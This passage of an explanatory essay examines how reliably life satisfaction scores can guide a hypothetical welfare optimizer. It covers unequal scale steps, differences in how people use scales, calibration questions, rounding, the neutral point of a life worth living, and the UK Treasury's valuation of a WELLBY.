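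Other methods mostly give lower figures:

| Method | Respondents | Average C |
|---|---|---|
| Moving sliders | 883 in the US and UK | 0.174 |
| Telling some people to use equal steps | 584 in the UK | 0.119 |
| Stating the size of each gap | 508 in the UK | 0.124 |
| Rating one's own height | 976 in the US and UK | 0.140 |
| Rating one's own height | 1,147 in the UK | 0.137 |
| Rating one's own weight | 976 in the US and UK | 0.235 |
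| Rating one's own weight | 1,147 in the UK | 0.171 |

In the second method, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of respondents to treat the steps as equal. Random selection makes this group about as satisfied as the other respondents, so a difference between the two groups' answers shows how far the others depart from equal steps.

The height test builds on work by the economist Andrew Oswald, who compared subjective ratings with objective measurements in 2008 and found a nearly linear relationship. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's version, people rate how tall they are from 0 to 10 and then give their actual height. If average height rises by the same amount from each rating to the next, the steps are equal. This avoids asking people to describe their own scale, but the result applies to happiness only if people use numbers the same way when rating happiness and height. Kaiser and Lepinteur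 cite evidence that they do, although the higher figures for weight suggest that the match isn't perfect.

People's later behavior provides another test. Kaiser and Oswald found in 2022 that each point of satisfaction lost in areas of life such as jobs, housing and health raises the chance of quitting by about the same amount. Bond and Lang would not accept this as proof of equal steps. They point out that exam scores predict wages, although nobody thinks every extra mark represents the same amount of learning. The relationship between reports and quitting could also be a straight line because two curves cancel out, one relating feelings to reports and the other relating feelings to quitting. Still, it would be surprising if they canceled out in several areas of life.

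Kaiser and Lepinteur find that how people space the answers is mostly unrelated to characteristics such as education and ethnicity, which explain less than 6% of the variation in C. That helps with averages over large groups, but less with choosing between Ann and Ben, where a C of 0.04 is enough to produce a tie.

### Directions are safer than trade-offs

To see how much published research depends on equal steps, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced the results of 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals. The papers' 1,610 regressions estimate how wellbeing varies with factors such as income or marriage, holding other factors fixed, and produce 28,522 estimates in total. About 60% of these estimates change sign under some relabelling that keeps the order. If C must stay within the range the slider task suggests, 0.15 to 0.20, about 25% do. Under two other measures of unevenness,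 the shares are 28% and 30%.

These figures describe the worst case, because an estimate counts as reversible if any scale within the limit would reverse it, even if nobody uses that scale. Also, 81% of the estimates are for background factors whose results the papers didn't print. The estimates that the papers base their conclusions on almost never change sign when they are statistically significant at the 5% level and C is in the plausible range.

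Statistical significance is less secure. About 85% of the main estimates with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance within that range, but 95% of the main estimates with a p-value below 0.001 remain significant at the 5% level under any relabelling.

Other scales have this problem too. In the top five economics journals, some relabelling can reverse 41% of estimates based on wellbeing scales, compared with 44% for political preferences, 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

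The relative sizes of effects are much less stable than their directions. Kaiser and Lepinteur illustrate this with 1.2 million responses to a US survey in which people placed their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Unemployment lowers the score and income raises it under every relabelling. If the steps are equal, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If C can be as high as 0.2, that amount could be anywhere from about $186,000 to $312,000.

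These amounts come from the ratio of the effect of unemployment to the effect of raising the logarithm of income by 1, which means multiplying income by about 2.7. The ratio is 1.65 if the steps are equal, but it can be as low as 0.9 or as high as 1,460 if any relabelling is allowed. Across nine studies that estimated both effects, the average ratio ranges from 2 to 5 for plausible values of C.

An optimizer with a limited budget has to use such ratios. Suppose it can either keep one person in work for a year or multiply three people's incomes by 2.7 for a year. If unemployment does twice as much harm as the higher income does good for each person, raising the incomes does more good, by 3 to 2. If it does five times as much harm, keeping the person in work does more good, by 5 to 3. Both options are good under every relabelling, but which one is better depends on the relabelling.

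Stretching part of the scale changes the ratio between the effects of unemployment and income because they affect different parts of the scale. If the ratio were the same at every boundary between answers, stretching would not change it. An optimizer can therefore identify safer trades by checking whether the ratio is the same at every boundary.

*Causal identification with subjective outcomes* (Goff, 2022) finds that we can compare the average effects of small rises in income and leisure, even if each person has a different and unknown reporting function. A small rise in either changes the answers only of people close to a boundary between two answers, so the comparison covers only those people. It also requires that neither income nor leisure is related to how people use the scale, which is more plausible when chance determines who gets more, as in a lottery.

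Unemployment is a yes-or-no condition, so Goff's result doesn't apply when comparing it with income. When a scale has many answers and people use nearly equal steps, treating the two estimates as comparable can overstate the effect of the yes-or-no condition by a factor of up to two. In Goff's simulations, though, the distortion was severe only when the effects were implausibly large.

### Equal steps in feeling and in value

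Even if every point represents the same amount of feeling, some points may matter more than others. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 300 people in the UK. Participants read about five imaginary lives, ranging from that of someone who loves their job, family and sport to that of someone too ill to work and always lonely. The lives' median satisfaction ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

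Participants also chose between having one of these lives for certain and a gamble between a better life and a worse one. The risk of the worse life started at one in two and fell until they accepted the gamble, to as little as one in a million. Some of the choices were medical decisions for themselves. In others, they acted as a policymaker, choosing between a policy that gave everyone the same outcome and one that would benefit some people and harm others. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know whether they would gain or lose.

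Participants chose between a life at 6 and a gamble between 4 and 8. Someone who only wanted the highest average score would accept any chance of 4 below one half. The typical participant, deciding for themselves, refused a risk of one in two but accepted one in five. Cooper and colleagues took a point between these risks and inferred that the loss from 6 to 4 mattered 2.2 times as much as the gain from 6 to 8, though the answers fit any ratio from 1 to 4. When deciding as a policymaker, the typical participant refused a risk of one in five but accepted one in ten, for an estimated ratio of 6.1.

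Most participants therefore had *concave* utility curves, which rise steeply at low levels of satisfaction and flatten at high ones. Excluding gambles that involved death, 79% were averse to risk for themselves and 87% to inequality between people.

The curves can change estimates of a whole country's wellbeing. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45 in 2023. Cooper and colleagues calculated the single score that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual spread of scores. This score was between 5.69 and 6.99, depending on whether they used the personal or policy choices and how they combined the participants' curves. Part of the gap between this score and the average may arise because people overweight small probabilities. A standard correction for this reduced the gap from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74.

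Gambles alone can't separate unequal steps in feeling from caution, but comparing personal and policy choices helps. Both used the same imaginary lives, so any unevenness in the steps in satisfaction between those lives was also the same. The extra aversion in the policy choices must come from something else, such as a concern for fairness or greater caution with other people's lives.

Suppose the optimizer divides the scale into two-point steps, starting from 2, and gives each step 2.2 times the weight of the one above it. Ann's fall from 5 to 2 then matters about two and a half times as much as Ben's rise from 5 to 9, so option B scores much higher, even if every point represents the same amount of feeling.

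Kaiser and Vendrik stress that stretching the lower steps to match people's feelings is different from giving extra moral weight to the unhappy. Stretching the steps corrects a measurement, while adding moral weight is a value judgement, even though the arithmetic can be identical. A curve estimated from gambles over reported scores already includes any unevenness in the scores, so an optimizer that uses this curve shouldn't straighten the scale first, or it would count the unevenness twice.

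### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing evidence would show which steps are longer. C doesn't distinguish a scale with long steps at the bottom from one with long steps at the top, but the first could put B ahead of A, while the second would tend to increase A's lead. Kaiser and Lepinteur say that their tests can't determine the exact shape. If sliders, response times and later behaviour all showed that the same steps were longer, it would be hard to attribute the result to any one method.

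Trades between durations, like Ann's between the bath and the song, would test more directly whether the steps are equal for feelings during the day, as long as a second minute of a feeling adds as much value as the first. Life satisfaction is harder to test this way because it is a judgement about a life, not a feeling with a duration.

Researchers could also tie the scale to an outcome such as the risk of suicide, and define equal steps as equal changes in that risk. Bond and Lang accept that this would solve the problem in principle, but warn that a different outcome might give a different scale. They also ask why researchers wouldn't just measure the outcomes themselves. If several outcomes gave the same spacing between steps, the choice of outcome would matter less, and happiness scores would cover effects that no single outcome captures.

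None of this would persuade someone who thinks that feelings can be ranked but have no sizes. On that view, the sliders show how people picture a scale, but the steps have no true spacing. An optimizer would then have to rely on comparisons that hold under any relabelling that keeps the steps in order, such as Kaiser and Vendrik's condition or a ranking of medians.

Kaiser and Lepinteur offer a practical test for anyone who thinks feelings have sizes. They recommend that researchers report how unequal the scale's steps would have to be to reverse each result, and what range of trade-offs plausible scales allow. A designer could require the same report for every choice an optimizer makes, and have the optimizer refer a choice to a person if a plausible scale would reverse it.

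## Does a 7 mean the same for two people?

Even if Ann and Ben both use equal steps, her steps may be larger or smaller than his, and she may place all her answers higher or lower. Two numbers can describe these differences. A person's *shifter* is how far above or below the average respondent they tend to answer, and their *stretcher* is how widely they spread their answers. If people's scales pivot around 6, a person's answer is

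r = 6 + α + β(w − 6),

where w is the answer an average respondent would give in the same state, α is the shifter and β is the stretcher. An average respondent has α = 0 and β = 1.

| | Average respondent | Shifter of −1 | Stretcher of 0.5 | Stretcher of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a worse state | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer in a better state | 8 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gain | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A shifter's scores are all too high or too low by the same amount. Someone who always answers a point too low looks less satisfied than an average respondent in the same state, but their score still rises by the right amount if their life improves. An optimizer that adds up scores for a fixed group can therefore ignore shifters, but one that favours the worst-off person can't, because it could pick the wrong person.

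A stretcher distorts gains too. The same improvement can add two points to one person's score and six to the score of someone who spreads their answers more widely, so the optimizer would treat it as three times as important for the second person. Suppose Ben is an average respondent and Ann has a stretcher of 0.75. Her three-point loss under option A equals a four-point loss on Ben's scale, so options A and B tie. If her stretcher is smaller than 0.75, B is better.

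### Rating the same thing

Ann's 5 and Ben's 7 could differ because their lives differ or because they use the scale differently. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, so they need them both to rate the same thing. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the scale they use for themselves. Suppose an average respondent gives a bleak life a 2 and a pleasant one a 6, while Ann gives them a 3 and a 6. Her ratings are three points apart and the average respondent's are four, so her stretcher is 0.75.

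The method needs two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for the imaginary person as for themselves. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone takes the story to describe the same level of wellbeing.

The economist Angus Deaton doubted the second assumption, according to *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023). Respondents may differ in how well they imagine another person's situation, and they may fill in missing details from their own lives. If a story mentions loneliness but not money, a rich reader may picture a comfortable home while a poor reader pictures unpaid bills, so the two would be rating different lives.

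Benjamin and colleagues therefore added pictures. One of their questions shows a grey circle and asks how dark it is, from 0 to 100. Something like vignette equivalence is easier to believe here than with stories, because people probably see much the same circle. But it's harder to believe that people use numbers for circles exactly as they do for their lives.

### Circles and stories

The 2023 study recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 5,970 people who finished the survey, the researchers analysed 3,358 who passed their quality checks and answered the main demographic questions. Each respondent rated 33 aspects of their own wellbeing and answered 18 *calibration questions*, whose true answer should be the same for everyone. Nine were about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on an imaginary continent,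 all shown in pictures. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime in the neighbourhood.

People who gave higher numbers to the pictures also tended to give higher numbers to their own lives. The correlation was only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with anyone's happiness, so even this small correlation is good evidence that people's habits in using numbers affect their wellbeing scores. The correlation was 0.39 for the vignettes, which may be because vignettes capture more of the relevant habits, or because respondents' own lives influenced how they rated the stories.

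The differences between people were large. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.9 points out of 100, and 95% of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. If Ann and Ben were two random respondents whose stretchers were unrelated to their answers, Ben's stretcher would have about a one in four chance of being more than a third larger than Ann's, which is enough to make B better than A.

An optimizer can't easily correct each person's answers for this. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error of a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, almost as large as the true spread between people (0.29). If Ann's estimate were 0.75, her true stretcher could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

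Averages over groups are more promising. Age, income, education and other personal characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% of the variation in stretchers, so most differences in scale use are between people in the same group. Benjamin and colleagues estimated how the remaining differences affect comparisons between groups, holding other characteristics fixed:

| Difference in score, out of 100 | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, corrected | Freedom from anxiety, raw | Freedom from anxiety, corrected |
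|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Being unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| Having a college degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| One step up in religious attendance | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The correction matters more for anxiety than for life satisfaction because freedom from anxiety averaged 54, and different groups' ratings of the calibration questions diverge around 54. Average life satisfaction was close to 70, where the groups use the scale in much the same way. Half of the apparent link between religious attendance and freedom from anxiety came from how religious people use the scale.

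Correcting for scale use and random error also cut the variance of life satisfaction by more than half, and about four-fifths of that reduction came from correcting for random error. An optimizer that used the raw answers and gave extra weight to low scores would overestimate how many people are miserable.

### A larger sample

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, asked two economists to assess the 2023 paper, and both praised the method. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The Mechanical Turk respondents were younger than the US population and more likely to have a degree or be unemployed. The other evaluator, Alberto Prati, worried that most surveys have room for only two or three calibration questions, and that it was unclear how well the correction works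 with so few.

Benjamin and colleagues have since surveyed about 10,000 members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel, using three vignettes about life satisfaction and three pictures. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) gives some of the results. Correcting for scale use raised the correlation between people's ratings of their own height and their actual height from 0.49 to 0.60, and the same correlation for weight from 0.23 to 0.51. This is strong evidence that the method removes real differences in how people use numbers, at least when they rate their bodies.

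This time the correction clearly changed the results for life satisfaction. The effect of unemployment grew from −5.8 to −7.2 points, and the effect of raising the logarithm of income by 1 grew from 3.7 to 5.9. To make up for unemployment, a person's income would have to rise to 4.9 times its current level by the uncorrected estimates, but only 3.4 times by the corrected ones. Two of the researchers said at the workshop that the correction could change the price of unemployment fivefold, but these figures imply a much smaller change.

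Kaiser pointed out a larger gap at the same workshop. All these corrections compare people in different circumstances, and nobody knows whether receiving cash or psychotherapy changes how someone uses the scale. If therapy teaches people to avoid extreme answers, for instance, their scores could change even if their feelings didn't. Kaiser suggested testing this directly by adding calibration questions to randomized trials.

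### How people choose a number

Interviews can show why people use a scale differently. For *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales from Long Cognitive Interviews*, a 2024 conference draft, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues asked 100 UK residents to rate their lives, then interviewed them for 30 to 60 minutes about how they arrived at the number. The residents' explanations were mostly coherent, and people with better lives generally gave higher numbers. But a later version of the study, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, still finds systematic differences in how people use the scale.

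Interviewees rated different periods of their lives. In the draft, 38% considered their life right now, 17% the past few years and 12% their whole life. Older people were more likely to judge their whole life, and some said they would give a lower number for the present because their health was getting worse or their friends were dying. A pensioner and a student who both say 7 may therefore be answering different questions, and stretching one person's scale to match the other's cannot correct for that.

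Many interviewees also refused to go above 8. Some said that life could always be better, and one thought a perfect life would be no fun. The interviewers came to think that these people were as satisfied as those who answered 10 but marked more strictly, like an examiner who gives an excellent essay 70 when a colleague would give it 88. This was only an impression, and the people who answered 10 may have been more satisfied. Still, it poses a difficulty for Plant's argument that respondents will converge on a shared scale. As he predicted, most interviewees had realistic lives in mind when they thought about the best possible life, but they didn't all use the same part of the scale.

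Fabian and colleagues sought a varied group of participants and recruited many through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of which habits exist than of how common they are. Large surveys can measure one habit directly. Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, studied people who simplify the scale by using only 0, 5 and 10.

In a Canadian survey of about 93,000 people aged 25 or over, 26% of those who hadn't finished high school answered 10, compared with 20% of those with post-secondary education. The less educated group was also more likely to answer 5 (9.1% against 3.7%) and 0 (0.88% against 0.27%). More extreme feelings among less educated people might explain the extra 0s and 10s, but not the extra 5s. Among 15-year-olds in 72 countries, those with lower maths scores were also more likely to choose 0, 5 or 10, which suggests that the cause is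 difficulty with numbers.

This kind of rounding can even put people in the wrong order. If Ann would answer 8 on the full scale but rounds to 10, she will seem happier than Ben, who answers 9. People who answer 9 could even be happier on average than people who answer 10. Stretching the scale afterwards can't undo the rounding, because an 8 that was rounded to 10 can no longer be told apart from a real 10.

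Barrington-Leigh instead estimates how many people in a group round their answers and what the group's scores would have been if nobody had. In one simulation, a third of respondents rounded, and their average fell from 7.0 to 6.8. In extreme cases, the error in a group's average could reach two points in either direction. Correcting for rounding raises the estimated benefits of education and income, so an optimizer using raw scores would probably spend too little on both.

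### When standards change

A person's scale can also change during their life. *Scale norming* is a change in what the points on someone's scale mean, rather than in how satisfied they are. Fabian and colleagues interviewed a woman with severe long COVID who rated her life a 7 because she could work part time again and walk her dog for 20 minutes. She thought she would have answered 7 or 8 in 2019, when she regularly ran half marathons, but she was clear that her life was much more satisfying then. An optimizer that compared the two scores would register little or no loss from her illness.

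If people's standards rise as their lives improve, scale norming could also hide progress. This might explain why, as Easterlin observed, Americans have become richer without reporting more happiness. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) tests this idea by combining people's ratings of their current lives with their ratings of their past lives. Suppose Ann rated her life 6 ten years ago and rates it 6 today, but now rates her life ten years ago at 4. If her memory is right, her life has improved by two points on today's scale.

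Prati and Senik apply a model of this kind to archival American data and find that wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, in line with GDP, health and education. They use the same idea to explain why Ukrainians report about as much life satisfaction as they did before the war, and why life satisfaction seemed so stable during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The Ukrainian case is persuasive, because it's hard to believe that the war has left people's lives as good as before. The American result depends more on memory. People who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was, and the colonoscopy patients showed how badly people can judge even an experience that has just ended. If Ann was at 6 ten years ago but remembers being at 4, the method will show an improvement that never happened.

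Calibration questions could help separate the two explanations. If Ann's standards have risen, she should now give a lower rating to the same vignette she rated ten years ago. If she is just misremembering, her rating should stay the same.

Even if people remembered the past perfectly, there would still be disagreement about what to count. People whose standards have risen may be no more satisfied, because they now want more. Someone who cares about life satisfaction could accept the raw scores and conclude that better lives have not made people more satisfied. Prati and Senik instead correct the scores to apply one standard to both periods. Neither set of scores is quite right for someone who cares about pleasure and pain, because a person can expect more from life and still enjoy an ordinary afternoon as much as before.

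### The feelings behind the numbers

A scale can also measure the same thing in different groups without having the same unit in each. *Life satisfaction around the world* (2025) finds that a life satisfaction questionnaire with several items measures largely the same thing across genders, age groups and 65 nations. That is encouraging, but such tests examine how answers to the different items relate to one another. If everyone in one country answered every item a point higher out of habit, those relationships would stay the same and the country would look more satisfied.

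Calibration questions can detect a habit like that because they are about something outside the respondent. For the same reason, they can't show how strongly anyone feels. Benjamin and colleagues call their corrected scores "common-scale" wellbeing rather than true wellbeing. They add that comparing the welfare of groups takes further assumptions, including that the corrected scores are related to utility in the right way.

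Even a perfect correction would therefore not resolve Robbins's doubt about whether Ann's satisfaction can be compared with Ben's. Suppose all of Ann's pleasures and pains are twice as strong as Ben's. They see the same grey circle and give it the same number. They both read about a lonely man who is too ill to work and give him a 2, although living that life would hurt Ann twice as much. The calibration questions would give Ann and Ben the same shifter and stretcher, and the optimizer would still count one of her points as equal to one of his.

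## Where does a life stop being good?

Correcting for how Ann and Ben use a scale could make their points the same size, but it wouldn't show which scores describe a life worth living. An optimizer needs a zero for that, and there are two candidates. The zero point on a life satisfaction scale is the level at which someone is equally satisfied and dissatisfied. The neutral point is the level at which living on is as good for someone as not existing, assuming they stay at that level and ignoring how their life affects anyone else.

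People can be dissatisfied with their lives and still want to go on living, though it seems natural that a life should stop being good at the same point where death stops being bad for the person. On a standard philosophical view, death is bad for someone when it deprives them of a good life they would otherwise have had. If positive wellbeing makes a life good and negative wellbeing makes it bad, the neutral point is where wellbeing is zero.

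### Better lives or longer lives

The Happier Lives Institute, a charity that studies which ways of giving do most for wellbeing, uses an example in the report on its 2023 pilot survey to show why the neutral point matters. One programme raises 100 people from 6 to 8 on a life satisfaction scale for a year, a gain of 200 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point lies. Another gives the same people an extra year of life at 6. That is worth 600 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, 200 if it is 4, and only 100 if it is 5, so the second programme could be better than the first, equally good, or worse.

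Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give a general formula for the value of saving a life:

value = Σ (Wₜ − N)(1 − δ)ᵗ + G × R

Here Wₜ is the person's wellbeing in each year t that they gain, N is the neutral point, and δ is a discount for uncertainty about the future. The last term adds the grief, G, that each of R other people avoids. Without grief or discounting, thirty more years at level 7 are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150, two and a half times as many, if it is 2.

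The neutral point matters even more for people with low scores. Thirty years at level 3 are worth 90 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, 30 if it is 2, and −60 if it is 5. Saving three people at level 3 therefore does more good than saving one at level 7 if the neutral point is 0. If it is 2, six people are needed, and if it is 5, no number is enough.

### Eight estimates

Dupret and Plant collected estimates from surveys that asked people about the neutral point or something close to it. These surveys include the institute's pilot and others by the research organisations IDinsight and Rethink Priorities, by Peasgood and colleagues, and by Jamison and colleagues.

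| Question or method | Researchers | Respondents | Estimate, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a ladder that is worse than dying | IDinsight | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| Level at which life stops being worth living | Happier Lives Institute | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trading length of life against its quality | Peasgood and colleagues | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Comparing policies that save people from dying | Jamison and colleagues | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
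| Level at which being alive is preferable to being dead | Rethink Priorities | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Comparing policies that save people from non-existence | Jamison and colleagues | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Level at which satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | Happier Lives Institute | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Level that is minimally acceptable for living an extra year | Rethink Priorities | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

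The eight estimates average 2.82, but none is between 2.54 and 5.30. The six lowest average 1.87 and the other two about 5.7, so 2.82 describes neither group well. Weighting by sample size gives an average of 2.58, with 88% of the weight on the two estimates by Jamison and colleagues.

Most of this evidence is thin. Six of the eight samples have 128 people or fewer, and five of the estimates come from unpublished work. Rethink Priorities and Jamison et al. also used 0–100 scales that mix several kinds of wellbeing. The Rethink Priorities scale runs from the worst pain, suffering and unhappiness to the best pleasure, positive experience and happiness, so dividing its scores by ten doesn't turn them into life satisfaction scores.

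Respondents may also know little about the part of the scale that matters most. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), a survey of 2,068 British adults, asks only about steps from 2 upwards, because so few people report lower scores that such lives are hard to imagine.

### How the question changes the answer

The institute's pilot shows the effect of wording most clearly, because the same people answered both questions. The first asked where they would put themselves if they were "just as satisfied as you were dissatisfied" with their life overall. About 70% chose 5. The second asked at what level their life would "cease being worth living" for them, disregarding any effects on others. Nearly half chose 0 and another fifth chose 1. The order of the questions made no significant difference.

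The scale limits the second answer. Someone who thinks their life would be worth living even at 0 couldn't choose a negative number, though they could select "other". If such people chose 0 instead, the average of 1.26 is too high.

The institute suggests several reasons for the gap between the two answers. Respondents might care more about happiness than satisfaction, and expect to be happy even if they were very dissatisfied. They might have imagined a bad patch rather than a bad life, or kept thinking of their families despite the instruction. Some may have felt it wrong to call any life not worth living unless it is truly miserable. Half of them answered the second question in 12.5 seconds or less, which left little time to think it through.

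Answers to the two Rethink Priorities questions are also far apart, at 2.49 and 6.05, although both questions concern staying alive. The phrase "minimally acceptable" may have led people to describe a decent standard of living instead of the point where death would be no worse. But Jamison and colleagues got nearly the same estimate whether their policies prevented deaths or brought new people into existence. This is some evidence that one neutral point could be used both for extending lives and for creating them, although a designer might still require new lives to be better than neutral, as Blackorby and colleagues recommend.

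### The case for 5, for 0 and for something between

If wellbeing is life satisfaction, someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied presumably has zero wellbeing, and more years at that level add none. This is the argument for setting the neutral point at 5, which Dupret and Plant consider at least a principled choice. But many people around the world answer below 5, and this neutral point implies that living longer is bad for them.

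Even a neutral point of 2 would place most Afghans' lives below neutral. *After 20-year war, Afghanistan reports lowest well-being in recorded history* (Pereira, 2025) gives an average life satisfaction of 1.28 for 2022, when the world average was 5.48. Two-thirds of Afghans answered 0 or 1, according to Our World in Data's *Afghans report the lowest life satisfaction in the world*. With a neutral point of 2, an optimizer would count thirty more years of life at 1.28 as a loss of about 22 WELLBYs.

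It is hard to accept that 75 British respondents could establish this about most of a country. The Afghan scores also come from a question about the best and worst possible life, so a British estimate for life satisfaction may not apply to them. An Afghan who answers 1 may be better off than a Briton who gives the same answer. Still, someone could believe that these scores describe very bad lives, and that this is a reason to improve them, without believing that these people would be better off dead.

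In 2020, the economist Richard Layard and colleagues set the neutral point at 0. This avoids giving anyone's life a negative value, but it does so even for a life of constant agony, because the scale has no answers below 0. Dupret and Plant think that 5 is arguably too high and 0 too low, but that any particular number in between is arguably ad hoc. Avoiding both extremes doesn't favour 2 over 3, and in the institute's example with the two programmes, it doesn't show whether the neutral point should be above or below 4.

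Dupret and Plant suggest that the point where a life stops being good may depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, a life is worth continuing when the person would be happy on average, whatever they think of their life. The neutral point would then be 5 on a scale where 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. If wellbeing is a person's own judgement of their life, people might also be entitled to decide how low that judgement must fall before their life stops being worth living.

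This could reconcile the low estimates with the high ones. People who place the neutral point at 2 for life satisfaction may expect to be neither happy nor unhappy overall at that level. Researchers could test this by measuring how happy people with a life satisfaction of 2 actually are. They would need a happiness scale that marks a neutral state, which the usual British happiness question doesn't do.

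Even a perfect measure of happiness would not settle where a life stops being good, because that also depends on how bad moments are weighed against good ones. Suppose Ann spends two-thirds of her time 1 point above neutral and one-third 2 points below. Her average is zero, so simple addition makes her life neutral. If suffering counts double, the same feelings put her life below neutral.

### The Treasury's choice

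The UK Treasury needs a neutral point to put a price on a WELLBY. Its guidance cites the estimate of 2 by Peasgood and colleagues but uses 1 in its own calculation. The calculation starts from the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), one year in full health, which the Treasury values at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their life satisfaction at about 8 on average. If a life at 1 is no better than death, a healthy year is worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs, so each WELLBY is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023. A separate method, based on what people would pay for more life satisfaction, gives about £16,000. The Treasury uses the midpoint, £13,000, as its central value.

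With a neutral point of 2, the lower figure would be £11,693. With 5 it would be £23,386, well above the current top of the range. The value of a healthy year stays at £70,158 in every case, because a higher neutral point means fewer WELLBYs in the year but a higher price for each. But a higher neutral point makes an improvement count for more compared with extra life. Raising someone's satisfaction by one point for a year is worth a seventh of a healthy year if the neutral point is 1, and a third if it is 5.

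HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) explains why officials chose a satisfaction score of 1. They thought 2 might be too high because only about 0.01% of people take their own lives, while many more report a satisfaction of 2 or below. They also wanted a number above 0 because some states of health have negative QALY values, meaning that people judge them worse than death. They called the choice uncertain and asked for more research.

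The comparison with suicide is weak evidence. A person whose life is bad for them may keep living because they fear dying, hope to recover or don't want to hurt their family. The argument would probably rule out 1 as well, since around 1% of British respondents answer 0 or 1, about a hundred times the share who take their own lives. Leaving room for lives worse than death is easier to defend, but it would support any number above 0.

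The guidance has not changed since 2021. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it. According to Hansard's record of the exchange, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), Reeves referred to the 2021 version and did not announce a revision.

### What more surveys could settle

Larger surveys could fix several of these problems. Researchers could check that respondents understood the question, make clear that the low score would be permanent, and interview people in poorer countries. They could also ask people whose satisfaction really is 1 or 2, since their answers may differ from those of people imagining it.

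Research on health shows how large that difference might be. The most widely used British valuations of health states come from about 3,000 members of the public, who judged states described to them. Their answers put about a third of the 243 possible states below death. In *People in states worse than dead*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) looked for people living in those states among 6,611 Swedes aged 65 or over, and found 115. About 45% of them said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives.

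The Swedes didn't say whether they would rather be dead, and more than half were not happy, but the results make it doubtful that most of them were in a state worse than death. The number of states rated worse than death also depends on how researchers pose the choice. British valuations for a newer, more detailed version of the health questionnaire used a different method, and only about 5% of states were rated worse than death.

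Surveys can measure the gap between how people judge poor health when they imagine it and when they live with it, but someone still has to decide which judgement to use. Bernfort and colleagues point out that this choice is normative. People in poor health know what it is like, while the wider public pays for the health service and may claim a say in what it should achieve.

Averaging the answers also involves a moral choice. Suppose Ben's life satisfaction is 3 and he says life stops being worth living at 4. Using the pilot's average of 1.26, an optimizer would count each extra year of his life as a gain of 1.74 WELLBYs, though by his own standard it is a loss of 1. If people are entitled to set their own neutral points, using the average overrides a judgment that was Ben's to make. But using each person's own neutral point could also be unfair. If Ann and Ben were both at 6 and Ann's neutral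 point were 0, each year of her life would count for 6 and each year of his for only 2, so the optimizer would save her first because his neutral point is higher. And nobody can ask people who don't exist yet where their neutral points are.

The Happier Lives Institute therefore contrasts a "data-led" approach, in which researchers try not to assume any theory of wellbeing, with a "theory-led" one, in which they choose a theory first and then work out where its neutral point would be. A purely data-led approach seems impossible, because researchers must decide whether to ask at what point people are dissatisfied or at what point they would rather not live, and the answers to those questions were four points apart.

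Dupret and Plant recommend showing how results change with the neutral point. In the institute's example, the extra year of life comes out ahead under the six lower estimates, and the better year comes out ahead under the two higher ones. More surveys about death might narrow the 0.56 to 2.54 range without changing which option comes out ahead, but setting the neutral point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance would reverse the result.

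## How much happiness balances how much suffering?

Even if everyone agreed on where zero lies, an optimizer would still need a rule for how many points above zero make up for one point below it. A one-to-one ratio seems natural if pleasant and unpleasant feelings are opposite ends of a single dimension. By 1999, psychologists had been arguing for more than 40 years about whether they are opposites in this sense.

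### One dimension or two

The psychologist James Russell describes feelings by how pleasant they are and how activated the person is. Excitement and calm are both pleasant, but an excited person is more activated. On this *bipolar* view, a person who is at all happy can't also be sad at that moment. Critics pointed out that people's ratings of pleasant and unpleasant feelings are often only weakly correlated. Russell and Carroll (1999) reply in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect* that the bipolar view doesn't always predict a strong correlation.

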